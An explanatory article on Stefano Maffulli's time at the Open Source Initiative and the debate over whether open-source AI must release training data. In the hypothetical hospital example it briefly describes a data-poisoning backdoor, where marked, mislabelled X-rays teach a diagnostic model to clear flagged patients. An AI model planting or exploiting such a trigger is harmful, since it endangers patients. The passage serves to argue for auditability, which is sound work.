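# Stefano Maffulli and the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI

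## Stefano Maffulli, the Open Source Initiative and how the definition was made

Stefano Maffulli is an Italian advocate of open-source software who was the first executive director of the Open Source Initiative (OSI), from September 2021 to October 2025. OSI is a US nonprofit, founded in 1998, that maintains the standard most programmers use to judge whether a software licence is open source. During Maffulli's term, it wrote a separate standard for artificial intelligence, the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), and released version 1.0 in October 2024. Some open-source advocates criticize the OSAID as too weak because a developer can meet it without publishing the data used to train the system. Some companies that publish little beyond a finished model consider it too strict.

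OSI's authority rests on the Open Source Definition, ten criteria for software licences that OSI co-founder Bruce Perens wrote in the 1990s. No law stops a company from calling any licence "open source". *Duane O'Brien Takes OSI's Hot Seat*, an article on the open-source news site FOSS Force, describes a convention that a licence does not count as open source until OSI approves it.

The criteria are based on four freedoms from the Free Software Definition: to use a program for any purpose, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Studying or modifying a program is impractical without its source code, the text that programmers write and that a computer translates into machine instructions. The second of the ten criteria therefore requires the source code in "the preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program", which is well understood for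 ordinary software.

Nobody had agreed on what open source meant for a system that learns. A simple example of such a system is a program that estimates rents. Its maker has training data on three flats: 40 square metres at 800 euros a month, 60 at 1,100 and 80 at 1,400. A second program searches for two numbers, a price per square metre and a fixed amount, that reproduce those rents. This search is called training. It finds 15 and 200, since 15 times the area plus 200 gives all three rents. Those two numbers are the weights. A large language model has billions of weights and learns from text, but it has the same ingredients.

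If the maker publishes only the formula with its two weights, anyone can use it to estimate rents, pass it on, or change the 15 to a 16. But nobody outside can discover that all three flats were in one street, or remove a flat with a mistyped rent and train again. So the preferred form for modification might be the two numbers, the program that found them, the list of flats, or all of these together. When OSI took up the subject in 2022, its main objective was to settle this question.

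### Why OSI acted, and why it hurried

Maffulli had worked in both activism and business. The Open Source Initiative (2021) introduced him as co-founder of the Italian chapter of Free Software Foundation Europe, which he led from 2001 to 2007. He then organised the developer community of OpenStack, a large open-source cloud computing project, and ran open-source marketing teams at several companies. The board hired him to help turn the mostly volunteer organisation into a professional one.

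*Keep changing*, Maffulli's farewell post for the Open Source Initiative, traces the organization's AI work to 2021, when GitHub announced Copilot, a tool that writes code using a model trained on existing code. Maffulli wrote that if nobody programs such a system in the usual sense, it is unclear what its "source code" would be. He also feared that policymakers would adopt or invent a definition of open-source AI without the open-source community, and that this would erode the definition of open-source software too.

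The other worry was misuse of the label. In February 2024 Maffulli told a US government agency, in remarks included in the Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Definition* (2024), that people were calling very different systems open source, from those released with code, data and no obligations to those released with little detail, no data and restrictive terms. He singled out the terms of Llama 2, Meta's language model, as favouring one company. The programme notes for *Moving a step closer to defining Open Source AI*, a FOSDEM workshop that month, give the same two reasons: Meta's use of the term, and European rules that already mentioned "free and open source AI".

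These worries determined the timetable. According to its final report on the process, the Open Source Initiative proposed in early 2023 a consultation that would run through 2024 and finish in 2025. Its partners objected that this was too slow. The board then set a deadline of October 2024 and added two conditions. Developers, deployers, users and people affected by AI decisions all had to support the text, and there had to be real AI systems that satisfied it. The second condition ruled out in advance any standard so demanding that no existing system could meet it.

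### From podcasts to a vote

The first stage, Deep Dive: AI, began in July 2022 and consisted of podcasts and four online panels with lawyers, researchers and engineers. OSI concluded from it that the traditional approach to software licensing could not cover an AI system. In September 2023 OSI added 18 webinars with 37 speakers. It also hired Do Big Good, a firm that specialises in co-design, which involves people in making the decisions that affect them.

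At workshops in Raleigh, Monterey and Addis Ababa that autumn, participants adapted the four freedoms to AI, and version 1.0 keeps their wording. It was harder to agree on what a person needs to exercise those freedoms. That discussion had stalled over training data, and early in 2024 OSI tried to restart it by giving the question to four working groups, each assigned to one AI system.

OSI chose the systems for their differences. Llama 2 was a commercial model with a restrictive licence and limited documentation. Pythia, from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, had a permissive licence. BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration, came with plenty of detail but a restrictive licence. OpenCV, an open-source computer vision library, represented AI that doesn't generate text or images. The final report names 32 members: ten in the OpenCV group, eight each for Llama 2 and BLOOM, and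 six for Pythia. Two of the Llama 2 members worked for Meta. Some forum members asked why OSI was spending time on a model that could never qualify. OSI answered that at this stage it wanted to know which parts people needed, regardless of their licence.

Members worked from a list of components in the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework: model parameters (which include the weights), training code, training datasets, research paper and so on. For each one they marked whether a person needs it to use, study, modify or share the system. Mer Joyce of Do Big Good added up the marks across all four groups and all four freedoms, and compared each component's total with the mean total, μ. The scale, which the Open Source Initiative's *How was Open Source AI defined?* sets out in part, ran as follows:

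| Votes for a component | Verdict |
| --- | --- |
| 2μ or more | required |
| 1.5μ to 2μ | likely required |
| μ to 1.5μ | maybe required |
| 0.5μ to μ | likely not required |
| below 0.5μ | not required |

Joyce published the results in March 2024 in *Report on working group recommendations*. The report listed model parameters, model architecture, supporting libraries, the code for running the model, and the code for training and testing it as required. It listed the code for preparing the data as likely required. Training datasets were listed as "maybe", with 20 votes: 13 for studying, six for modifying, one for using and none for sharing.

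Adding up votes across the four freedoms put training data at a disadvantage. A component that people need to study and modify a system, but not to run or share it, can get at most half of the possible votes, even though withholding it would take away two of the four freedoms. Joyce also chose to set the cutoff for required components just above "maybe", explaining that the totals dropped sharply there, so draft 0.0.6, of 10 March 2024, left training datasets off the list.

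### Drafts, tests and release

The groups next examined the legal documents attached to each required part. *Report of working group document review* links this step to draft 0.0.7. From May to July, volunteers tested the drafts on 13 systems that their makers called open. OSI wanted to know whether a definition that did not require data would admit systems such as Llama 2, and whether it would still include Pythia, whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States.

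Most reviewers could not finish because they could not find the necessary documents. Among the reviews that reached a result, Llama 2 failed and Pythia passed. OSI considered its hypothesis confirmed but admitted that the test was small. Even a larger test would have been weak, because the developers had published their material before the definition existed, so their behaviour could not show what a company would do if it wanted to pass while disclosing as little as possible. OSI concluded from the reviewers' difficulty that it should keep certifying licences and not start certifying individual AI systems.

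Draft 0.0.9 followed on 22 August, according to All Things Open's *OSI to host State of the Source Track on Tuesday, October 29* (2024). OSI's plan required support from six groups: makers of AI systems, writers of licences, regulators, licensees, end users, and people affected by a system they didn't choose to use. The release candidate needed at least two supporters from each group, and the final text needed at least five. It is hard to check whether OSI met these minimums because its launch list sorts institutions under different headings, with none for regulators or licence writers and only two names under affected people.

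Eighteen specialists from 15 countries met in Paris on 10 and 11 October 2024 to discuss training data, by then the most contentious part of the text, and to write recommendations on how to design, license and regulate datasets. OSI did not wait for their white paper before announcing version 1.0 on 28 October at the All Things Open conference in Raleigh, North Carolina. The Mozilla Foundation, EleutherAI and Bloomberg were among the first endorsers.

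The definition the Open Source Initiative released grants the four freedoms and requires developers to provide three things so that users can exercise those freedoms: data information (a detailed account of the training data, though not necessarily the data itself), the code used to train and run the system, and the parameters.

OSI has given different figures for how many people took part. In its final report, OSI counted "over 50" volunteers in the co-design process, and Maffulli wrote of "over 50 global experts" in his farewell post. OSI's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) gives a figure of "over 100 participants from 27 countries", which covers everyone OSI convened "over the past years", with no breakdown. The vote on components involved only the 32 members of the working groups.

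### The charge that OSI steered the outcome

A month before the release, a forum member called Sam, who was building an open-source AI project at the volunteer lab Kwaai, recounted the votes on training datasets. The two tallies appear in *We heard you*, a thread on the Open Source Initiative's forum.

| Needed in order to | OSI's count | Sam's recount |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use | 1 | 6 |
| Study | 13 | 15 |
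| Modify | 6 | 6 |
| Share | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 20 | 28 |

The gap came from eight negative votes. Of the four groups, only the Llama 2 group could mark a component −1, for "not necessary". Joyce dropped the option after that first group because it complicated voting, but then added all the totals together, so the Llama 2 members' negative votes cancelled votes cast in other groups. Sam pointed out that one of the two Meta employees had voted at every opportunity against requiring data.

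OSI staff at first defended the method. Then Nick, in *We heard you*, conceded on OSI's behalf that Sam was right, said that each −1 should count as 0, and apologised. In the final report OSI added that the corrected tally gave "the same results". That is consistent with Sam's own numbers, despite the jump from 20 votes to 28. Sam's published totals come to 529 votes over 27 components, a mean of 19.6. Twenty-eight votes is 1.4 times the mean, which is still "maybe required" on OSI's scale.

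Sam reached a different verdict by replacing the scale with a clustering method, which sorts totals into groups of similar size. It put training datasets in the upper group when Sam asked for two groups and in the middle one when Sam asked for three. The counting error was real, but correcting it does not settle how training datasets should be classed, because the result depends on where somebody draws the line. OSI has explained its own line in two ways. In March 2024 Joyce pointed to the drop in votes, while the final report describes the line as arbitrary, a device for testing a hypothesis.

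In a longer post, *The Missing Third Leg*, Sam argued that OSI had decided from the start to leave out the data and that the process amounted to corporate capture, with sponsors such as Google and Cisco heard above the community. As part of the evidence, Sam cited the first public town hall, in January 2024, where a speaker already wondered whether a detailed description of the data might be enough. Sam drew this from machine transcripts that another AI model had summarised, and the speaker's question is weak evidence that OSI had already made its decision. A complaint from another participant, in *We heard you*, has more substance. In 2023, when part of the discussion still ran on a closed mailing list, this person had asked for documentation of the process and of people's roles, and had heard that transparency was not a priority.

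OSI replied, also in *We heard you*, that it had meant the process to be inclusive and to represent many interests, and had never meant it to be democratic. It said the split vote on data showed no consensus and had only provided a hypothesis to test. Its stated purpose was to let open-source developers build powerful systems in every field, including medicine, where they often cannot legally publish the data.

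Stefano Zacchiroli, a computer scientist in the Llama 2 group, had wanted training data to be required for studying and modifying. By Sam's count, he cast 49 negative votes across all components, more than the rest of his group combined, apparently without realising that they cancelled other people's votes. That looks like the result of a badly designed ballot, not a plan by Meta. But in *We heard you*, Zacchiroli also asked OSI to stop presenting the outcome as the working groups' consensus, because he did not think there had ever been one. He called it a political decision that OSI was entitled to make, and a month later he endorsed version 1.0. His account fits the evidence better than Sam's. The tallies don't show that a company dictated the result, but OSI can't use them to justify it either.

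### The 2025 election and the change of leadership

The dispute continued in OSI's board election in early 2025. FOSS Force reported a year later that several candidates who opposed the AI definition were disqualified, that some members called the election unfair, and that others questioned the vote count. Perens also opposed the definition and thought simply applying the original Open Source Definition to AI would have been better. The article includes no reply from OSI about the disqualifications or the count, so it gives only the complainants' side.

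FOSS Force also reported that some people, whom it did not name, thought Maffulli left because of the election. The Open Source Initiative instead said, in *OSI charts next phase for the organization with executive director search* (15 September 2025), that he would leave in October to expand his work on open-source AI and data governance. Maffulli described his time there as a four-year term and wrote that the definition "must continue to evolve".

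Deborah Bryant, formerly OSI's US policy director, ran the organisation in the interim. Bryant (2026) announced in *Welcoming the New Executive Director!* that Duane O'Brien had taken over on 13 April 2026. O'Brien had managed open-source programmes at Indeed, PayPal and Capital One, and when he was appointed he had given no indication of his views on the AI definition.

He inherited a text that OSI had always expected to revise. The final report assigned a committee to suggest changes every quarter. All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), the notice for a conference session a year after the release, promised news of recommendations to the board for an updated version. But version 1.0 was still current when OSI opened a new round of discussions in Raleigh on 21 October 2026, with a second meeting planned for Barcelona six days later.

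The format is very different from that of 2024. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) describes small meetings of people from universities, industry, government and civil society under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. The Raleigh invitation, OSI's *Open Source AI Salon*, asked recipients not to share the link. OSI had concluded from the first round that taking feedback only in public had put some participants at a disadvantage, and that companies had lacked the time to agree on official positions. Private meetings may help with that, but they also make it harder for outsiders to check OSI's sums, as Sam did in 2024.

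## Whether open-source AI must release its training data

The OSAID's rule on training data is a single clause. A developer must publish data information, which means describing the training data in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". In the text of version 1.0, the Open Source Initiative lists three things that this must include:

- a complete description of all the training data, including data the developer cannot share: where it came from, what it covers, and how the developer obtained, selected, labelled, processed and filtered it
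- a list of all the training data that is publicly available, and where to get it
- a list of all the training data that third parties can supply, and where to get it, even if they charge a fee

The developer must release this information under terms that OSI approves, along with code that fully specifies how it processed the data.

The Open Source Initiative tightened its training-data requirements while drafting *The Open Source AI Definition*. In draft 0.0.8, it classed training datasets as optional and asked only that a skilled person could recreate the system with "the same or similar data". It asked for a "detailed description" of the data in the release candidate and a "complete" one in the final text.

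### What OSI wrote and how OSI explains it

The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes by what the law lets people do with it. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025), a white paper for the think tank Open Future in partnership with OSI, uses the same classes and gives the first three examples below.

| Class | Example | What the FAQ requires | What the text of 1.0 requires |
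| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare it | OpenStreetMap's map data | the data itself | a description, and a link if the data is public |
| Public: anyone can inspect it while it stays online | Common Crawl, an archive of web pages | full details of where to get it | a description and a link |
| Obtainable: a third party supplies it, perhaps for a fee | ImageNet, a collection of labelled images | full details of where to get it | a description and the supplier |
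| Unshareable: privacy law or another constraint prevents sharing | patient records | a detailed description | a description |

The two columns differ in the first row because OSI wrote in the FAQ that open data "must be shared", which the clause does not require. Other accounts from OSI and its supporters also describe a stricter requirement than the clause does. An OSI spokesperson said in The New Stack's *The Open Source AI Definition* (2024) that developers need "the data itself, unless it's illegal". Training slides from the OSPO Alliance (2025), a network for open-source offices inside organisations, list "the actual dataset, when allowed". About a year after the release, Maffulli gave the requirement as "Full dataset (unless legally impossible)" in a recorded talk, *Data is the key to Open Source AI*.

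Suppose a company pays writers for 50,000 sample answers and trains a chatbot on them. It owns the copyright and could lawfully publish the answers, but they aren't publicly available and no third party sells them. Maffulli's account of the definition would require the company to release the answers, but the text only requires it to describe them. One could object that the three items the definition lists are only a minimum, and that no description of the answers would let a skilled person build an equivalent chatbot. OSI doesn't certify individual systems, so the company would decide for itself whether its description was sufficient.

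Nearly all of Maffulli's arguments for withholding data concern data that a developer cannot safely or lawfully share, but version 1.0 also lets developers withhold data they could share but prefer not to. Moving the FAQ's rule into the definition would remove that exemption, and OSI and its critics would then disagree only about legally restricted data.

### Whether training data is source code

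Maffulli and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) start from a difference between AI and ordinary software. Programmers write the Linux kernel as readable text, and anyone can rebuild the working program from it. According to the OSI's FAQ, nobody programs a large language model this way, and even its makers struggle to repeat the training. People who modify a trained model don't necessarily use the original data. They often fine-tune the model, which means training the existing weights a little further on new examples.

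That fairly describes much everyday work on models, but makers also change the data and train again, as in the case of the mistyped rent, and outsiders can't do that without the data. The software developer Paul Barker made this the central objection in *The Open Source AI Definition is not fit for purpose*. To learn how a model would differ without some part of its data, a person has to hold everything else constant. Someone who rebuilds the model from similar data introduces other differences and can't tell which one changed the result.

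Having the training data does not guarantee that someone can rebuild a model exactly. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, explains that the weights also depend on random numbers, software versions and hardware, although one research team reproduced seven models exactly. This dependence is a reason to ask for more than the data, but it does little to support OSI's view that the data is less important than source code.

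The critics disagree about whether training data is source code. Perens told Cassel (2024), in *The Case Against OSI's Open Source AI Definition*, that it is, even in a system whose data keeps growing while it runs. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), which maintains the Free Software Definition, disagrees. Kooyman and Siewicz, in *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, wrote that the non-software parts of such a system have no equivalent of source code. They still concluded that "training data should be free", because users need to be able to retrain from scratch as well as add to existing training.

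In the forum thread *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, a defender of OSI welcomed the FSF's view of source code as agreement on a fundamental point. But the FSF's position shows that a person can accept OSI's premise and reject its conclusion. The four freedoms include the freedom to study a system, and OSI itself calls training data important for that. An argument about how people modify models doesn't address this freedom. OSI's FAQ also counts "all legally shareable data" as part of the preferred form for modification, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people who modify models don't need it.

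### Data that a developer may use but not pass on

The legal argument against requiring release is stronger. In *For the good of us all*, an essay for All Things Open, Maffulli pointed out that European Union exceptions for text and data mining let developers train on copyrighted works but not redistribute them. In its FAQ, OSI also cites health privacy and the protection of Indigenous knowledge. It adds that a developer may be confident that it can use some material at home but unable to promise the same to someone in another country, since even the public domain varies between countries.

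Before the release, the Open Source Initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information* gave three cases. The Pile, the dataset used to train Pythia, was under legal challenge in the United States and had gone offline, though it appeared to be legal to share in Japan. Dolma, the dataset behind the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, seemed to carry the same legal risks, but nobody had sued. In federated learning, many computers each train on their own data and send back only changes to the weights, so there is no single dataset to publish. OSI asked whether a model could be open source only in Japan, and whether it would stop being open source when its dataset disappeared. It also suspected that makers of closed models used the same questionable data. They are harder to sue because they disclose less, so requiring disclosure puts honest developers at greater risk of being sued.

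Maffulli warned in the essay that mandatory publication "could inadvertently force developers to violate copyright laws". A forum member answered in *On the current definition of Open Source AI* that a definition doesn't force anyone to do anything, and that a developer who can't publish the data can call the system freeware or something else. The security writer Bruce Schneier made a similar suggestion about medical models in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* (2024). He quoted OSI's reasons for excluding some data and asked, "How about we call this 'open weights' and not open source?"

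This reply refutes the claim about forced lawbreaking but is weaker on the disappearing dataset. The same forum member proposed that the developer train a new version without the missing data, and compared the situation to Redis, a database whose owner switched to a restrictive licence. But the old releases of Redis stayed open source. Under the forum member's rule, the old model would lose its status even though its makers had not changed it, and a new version might be expensive to train. OSI was right that a full-data rule would make the label less stable. Whether that is worse than a label that gives users less information about the system is a separate question.

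### Small datasets and medicine

OSI also argued that requiring developers to release all training data would confine open-source AI to a "tiny" niche. A participant in the forum thread *Training data access* expected this rule to leave "few, if any, open source models" apart from toys and research models. Barker, who supports the rule, agreed that there isn't enough openly licensed text to train a large language model and accepted that no such model would count as open source.

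The prediction of a near-empty category was already too pessimistic. Cassel noted that the French company Pleias released a dataset of over two trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of permissively licensed text about two weeks after version 1.0, and that some developers were publishing language models with their data. But open collections are still small compared with what closed developers use, which Tarkowski counts as a real disadvantage, so the prediction of a handicap is reasonable.

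More open text does not help in medicine, where the data is private because it is about patients. The FSF gives the most careful answer to this problem. It accepts that developers can have "valid moral reasons" for withholding personal medical data. It would still call the application nonfree, but allows that using it could be "ethically excusable" if it helps with a vital job such as diagnosing disease. The FSF therefore separates what users can do with a system from whether it is acceptable to build or use it, two questions that OSI answers together. Users still cannot study the withheld records, however good the reason for withholding them. OSI argues that the name "open source" is also a reward, and that a hospital that cannot earn it has less reason to publish its code and a thorough description of its data.

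### The comparison with the GNU GPL

Finally, Maffulli argued that free software has always made exceptions. The GNU General Public License (GPL), which Richard Stallman wrote, requires anyone who distributes a program to supply its source code. Maffulli quoted the license's exemption for whatever normally comes with the major parts of the operating system, such as the compiler or kernel, and called data information "the same approach".

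In the OSI forum thread *Squaring the Circle of Open Source AI without Data*, a critic replied with the example of Emacs, a free text editor. People can run Emacs on Apple's proprietary macOS and check what Emacs does, because the operating system is separate from the program. But the critic argued that training data is "fundamentally tied to the system's output".

The critic is right, and the GPL's wording supports the point. The exemption covers components that normally come with the operating system, so the recipient generally has them already. Training data such as a hospital's patient records doesn't come with a computer. The exemption also lapses if the component "itself accompanies the executable". Training data doesn't literally accompany a model, but its effects do, since they are stored in the weights. Maffulli's comparison holds only as a historical precedent, in that the free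 software movement tolerated some closed components so that free programs could spread. That is a reason to consider a compromise, but it doesn't show that this one is good.

OSI's FAQ makes a better comparison, to reproducible builds. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets an identical program. The Open Source Definition has never required this, so OSI sees no reason to require it of AI. But that definition does require all the source code, which gives outsiders what they need to attempt a rebuild. If an AI system's training data can't be shared, outsiders have to use other data in its place.

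### What the critics want instead

Perens wanted OSI to publish a procedure for applying the existing definition to both the software and the data. He called the OSAID "less than Open Source" and feared that a second definition would invite a third, perhaps a commercial one without the "troubling rights", until every company had its own. A year later he told FOSS Force that if a system remembers its conversations, its users become contributors to it, and many would prefer to keep what they type private. This is a problem for his own view, because if remembered conversations are source code, a useful assistant can hardly ever be open source.

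Amanda Brock, chief executive of the British nonprofit OpenUK, told FOSS Force that openness makes sense only for individual components, such as software, data and weights, because each has its own rights and licences. She would keep the existing definitions and perhaps add one for models, but she does not ask for a stricter OSAID. OpenUK avoids the phrase "open source AI" where it can.

The Software Freedom Conservancy, a US nonprofit that supports free software projects, objects most to the definition's timing. Its policy fellow Bradley Kühn (2024) complained in *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”* that the definition "fails to require reproducibility by the public" and should have been a set of recommendations. Once companies rely on version 1.0, he argued, OSI will find it nearly impossible to tell them that their systems no longer qualify. He believed that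 public, freely licensed training data was the ideal and the preferred form for modification, but he did not know whether it was the only acceptable arrangement and thought an answer would take at least a decade. A few days earlier, the Conservancy had described that ideal for programming assistants in *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) and expressly declined to make it a definition.

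Debian, the volunteer project behind a widely used free operating system, came closest to adopting a rule. Its guidelines were the model for the Open Source Definition. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) records a proposal by the developer Mo Zhou, with eight seconders, to keep models out of the main archive if they were released without their original training data or program. The proposal left open whether they could go in the separate "non-free" section. Such models might meet the OSAID and still fail this test, according to an appendix.

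Other Debian developers disagreed. In the mailing-list message *Re: Draft: Proposal Alternative* (2025), one of them discussed a rival draft that relied on data information and could accommodate a spam filter trained on mail that nobody may redistribute. Russ Allbery, in LWN's *Distributions quote of the week* (2025), liked the simplicity of "source code for everything, no exceptions" but wanted the project to be sure what it was agreeing to. Zhou gave up on a vote in May, explaining in *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was "underprepared". Sam Johnston, a Debian developer, had told Cassel months earlier that Debian had already rejected the OSAID, but the project had not voted and the rejections came from individual developers.

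### A hospital's diagnostic model

Suppose a hospital trains a model to detect pneumonia on 80,000 chest X-rays from its own patients, which its radiologists have labelled. To meet version 1.0 of the definition, it must publish the weights and the complete code for preparing the images, training the model and running it. The X-rays stay private, but the hospital must describe them: the years and clinics they came from, the range of patients, how staff chose and labelled the images, and which ones they discarded. If it also used public or purchased images, it must list them and their sources.

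A second hospital can run the model on its own patients, measure the model's error rates by sex and age, and fine-tune it. It can also collect its own X-rays in the same format and train a new model with the published code. This is what OSI means when it asks for enough detail to create "a dataset with identical structure".

Suppose that 10,000 of the original X-rays came from portable scanners, which staff wheeled to the sickest patients, and that 6,000 of those showed pneumonia, compared with 3,500 of the other 70,000. The model could learn to recognise portable scanners and treat their use as a sign of disease. The published description might accurately state that the images came from two types of scanner and that about 12% showed pneumonia, without revealing that the rate was 60% for one type and 5% for the other. If the second hospital uses portable scanners for everyone, it will notice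 false alarms, and fine-tuning may reduce them. But to find the cause, it would have to suspect the scanner and run its own tests, whereas the original records would let it count the pneumonia cases for each type of scanner.

Mistakes in the labels are harder to fix, because the second hospital can't look up a doubtful X-ray, correct its label and retrain the original model. The hospital could also miss a deliberate fault. If someone had added 200 X-rays of diseased lungs to the training data, each labelled healthy and with a small mark in the corner, the model might learn to clear any patient whose X-ray has that mark. Tests on X-rays without the mark would not trigger the fault. Hatta argues that nobody can audit a large model by reading its weights, so an outsider has to check that the stated inputs produce it. The second hospital can't run that check without the original X-rays.

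Substantial equivalence is also hard to test. Suppose the first model finds 92% of pneumonia cases and the second hospital's rebuilt version finds 87%. The difference could come from different patients, chance in training or missing details in the data description. OSI defines a skilled person in its FAQ, but version 1.0 of its definition gives no measure of equivalence or margin of error.

OSI wrote in the FAQ that open source should give everyone "the same rights and ability to fork as the original developers", where forking means developing one's own version. The first hospital fails this test because only its staff can go back to the records. A group of hospitals that used federated learning would come closer to passing, since no member could inspect the others' records either. The group is a better case for data information than the single hospital, but OSI's usual medical example doesn't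 distinguish the two.

A full-data rule would not give the second hospital the X-rays, because privacy law would still prevent their release. That hospital would receive the same files under a different name, or fewer files if the first hospital lost interest in publishing. It needs a lawful way to examine the records without copying them, and neither definition provides one.

### Maffulli's turn to data governance

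Maffulli turned next to arrangements of that kind. Tarkowski's white paper, published in January 2025, grew out of the Paris meeting on training data. In it, Tarkowski acknowledges that whether an open system needs open data "remains unresolved", and asks how more data could become available on fair terms. In his summary, Maffulli described a move from open data alone to a "data commons", in which communities and institutions govern different kinds of data under different rules. One proposal is for trusted intermediaries that hold data and control access to it. Others cover records of where data came from, ways for rights holders to state their wishes, payment for contributors, environmental costs and public policy.

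The paper also describes a dilemma that a simple demand for open data does not address. Communities that have collected material in their own languages may fear that large companies will exploit it. Restricting access protects these communities but reduces the data available to everyone, including other communities like theirs.

In the 2025 talk, Maffulli spoke of a "broken social contract" between AI developers and the public, who create the data and are also subject to the systems built from it. He argued that copyright works tolerably for software because programmers have spent 40 years attaching notices and tracking versions. There is no such practice for pictures and music, so a photograph under a free licence may end up on a billboard, and the billboard in a film, with no record of the original terms.

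He also mentioned that open image datasets usually contain web addresses and a download script instead of pictures, so each person who builds the dataset may get a slightly different one. Version 1.0 accepts this kind of list for public data, so Barker's objection applies even when all the data is public. To meet it, a developer would have to keep a copy of the data and have the right to share it.

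Maffulli pointed to two efforts to repair the contract. Creative Commons, the nonprofit behind the best-known free licences for creative works, was developing signals that creators could attach to their work. A group at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets technical standards for the internet, was agreeing on a vocabulary for the same purpose. These efforts would help creators tell developers what they may do with a work, but would not require developers to show anyone what they had used.

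## Whether releasing a model's weights is enough

Many companies that call a model open publish the weights and enough code to run them, but withhold the training code and the details of the data. How useful this is depends on what the user wants to do.

Suppose the maker of the rent program had typed 1,700 euros instead of 1,400 for the largest flat. The line that best fits the three flats, by the usual least-squares method, would then have a price of 22.5 euros per square metre and a fixed amount of −150. Anyone who downloads those two weights can estimate rents on their own computer. They can also fine-tune the program by adjusting the weights to fit some local flats, and pass on the result if the licence allows it. But they can't tell from the weights that a rent was mistyped. If they had the training code and a good description of the data, they could collect similar flats and train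 a new program. If they also had the original list of flats, they could delete the bad entry, run the code again and get 15 and 200.

In the Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026), Katie Steen-James wrote that people with a large model's weights can run it for the price of hardware and electricity, choose who hosts it, and fine-tune it without handing their data to a provider. They can also test its behaviour and examine its internal calculations. But they need the code and at least a good account of the training data to find out where a behaviour came from, or to retrain the model without a particular data source.

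### The code and parameters clauses

The Open Source Initiative requires "the complete source code used to train and run the system", released under a licence it has approved. Its examples include the programs that filtered the data, the training program with its settings, the tests, the model's architecture, and the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces the model can process.

Requiring developers to release training code goes further than the Open Source Definition, which never required them to release the compiler that turns their source code into a working program. The Open Source Initiative explains in its FAQ that compilers are standardised and training code is not. That is a good reason for the requirement when people want to train a model from scratch, but a weaker one when they want to fine-tune it, which they can do with standard free tools.

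The parameters clause covers the weights and other settings, which developers must release under "OSI-approved terms". OSI avoided the word "licence" because nobody knows yet whether copyright applies to numbers produced by training, but it expects an explicit statement that the parameters are free for everyone to use. OSI lists checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved partway through training, only as something a release "might include".

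Under version 1.0 of the definition, a company that calls only its model's weights open source must still provide the data information and the code used to produce them. Releasing the weights under Apache 2.0, a licence OSI has approved for software, is therefore not enough to make them open source. Similarly, a compiled program isn't open source if its maker withholds the source code, whatever its licence.

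The comparison between weights and compiled programs is imperfect, because compiled programs are very hard to change, while people fine-tune weights every day. OSI relied on the fact that people can fine-tune weights when it argued that training data isn't source code, and a company could make the same argument about training code. OSI's case that weights alone aren't enough is therefore strongest for the freedom to study a model, and for changes that fine-tuning can't reliably make, such as removing the influence of a data source.

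### Restrictive licences and missing parts

Meta's Llama models are a confusing example because they fall short of the definition in two separate ways. Their licence restricts who may use them and for what, and Meta has released neither the training data nor a full description of it.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License* requires users to follow an acceptable use policy. A company that had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must also get a separate licence from Meta, but a start-up that passes that number later does not need one. Llama 4's terms withhold rights to its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from people in the European Union, as a reader complained on the Open Source Initiative's forum.

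The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is still not Open Source* judges Llama 3's license by the older Open Source Definition, which forbids discrimination against groups of users or fields of work, and finds that the license fails on both counts. Amanda Brock of OpenUK came to the same conclusion in ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper*. This conclusion doesn't depend on how AI differs from software.

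McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Almost 650,000 had a licence. About 61.5% of those licences were standard open-source ones, and 12.1% restricted how people could use the model. But most models under popular open-source licences came without training code or data, which makes them open-weight models.

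A developer can correct a restrictive licence by replacing it. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model with restrictions on use and its R1 model under the permissive MIT licence. Stability AI moved its image generator Stable Diffusion to an open-source licence and then back to a restrictive one. Parts missing from a release take more work to supply, and a company may have stronger reasons to withhold them.

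### Meta's reply and the case for open weights

Meta rejected version 1.0 on the day OSI released it. "There is no single open source AI definition," a spokesperson said in SiliconANGLE's *OSI clarifies what makes AI systems open-source* (2024), adding that older definitions didn't cover the complexities of current models. OODA Loop's *Open source AI must reveal its training data per new OSI definition* also quotes Meta's promise to keep working with OSI "regardless of technical definitions". Complexity is a fair point to raise about training data, but it doesn't explain why a licence that singles out large competitors should count as open source.

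Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has given commercial and political reasons for releasing models' weights, but these don't settle whether the models should be called open source. He told investors that open-source software often becomes an industry standard, which makes it easier for Meta to build other people's improvements into its products (Davies, *What is open source AI?*, 2024). By August 2026 he was warning about a few companies or governments controlling advanced AI (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026).

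While the Open Source Initiative (OSI) was still drafting its definition, The Economist's *Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's beef with the open-source AI community* reported that Meta disliked the yes-or-no test for calling AI open source. Meta thought a spectrum of openness suited models that cost so much to develop. Maffulli answered in 2025 that open source is a threshold. According to OSI's account of his talk, he pointed out that Linux and BSD, two free operating systems, both qualify despite having quite different licences.

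I'd expect no conflict between these views, and OSI's own staff have endorsed both.

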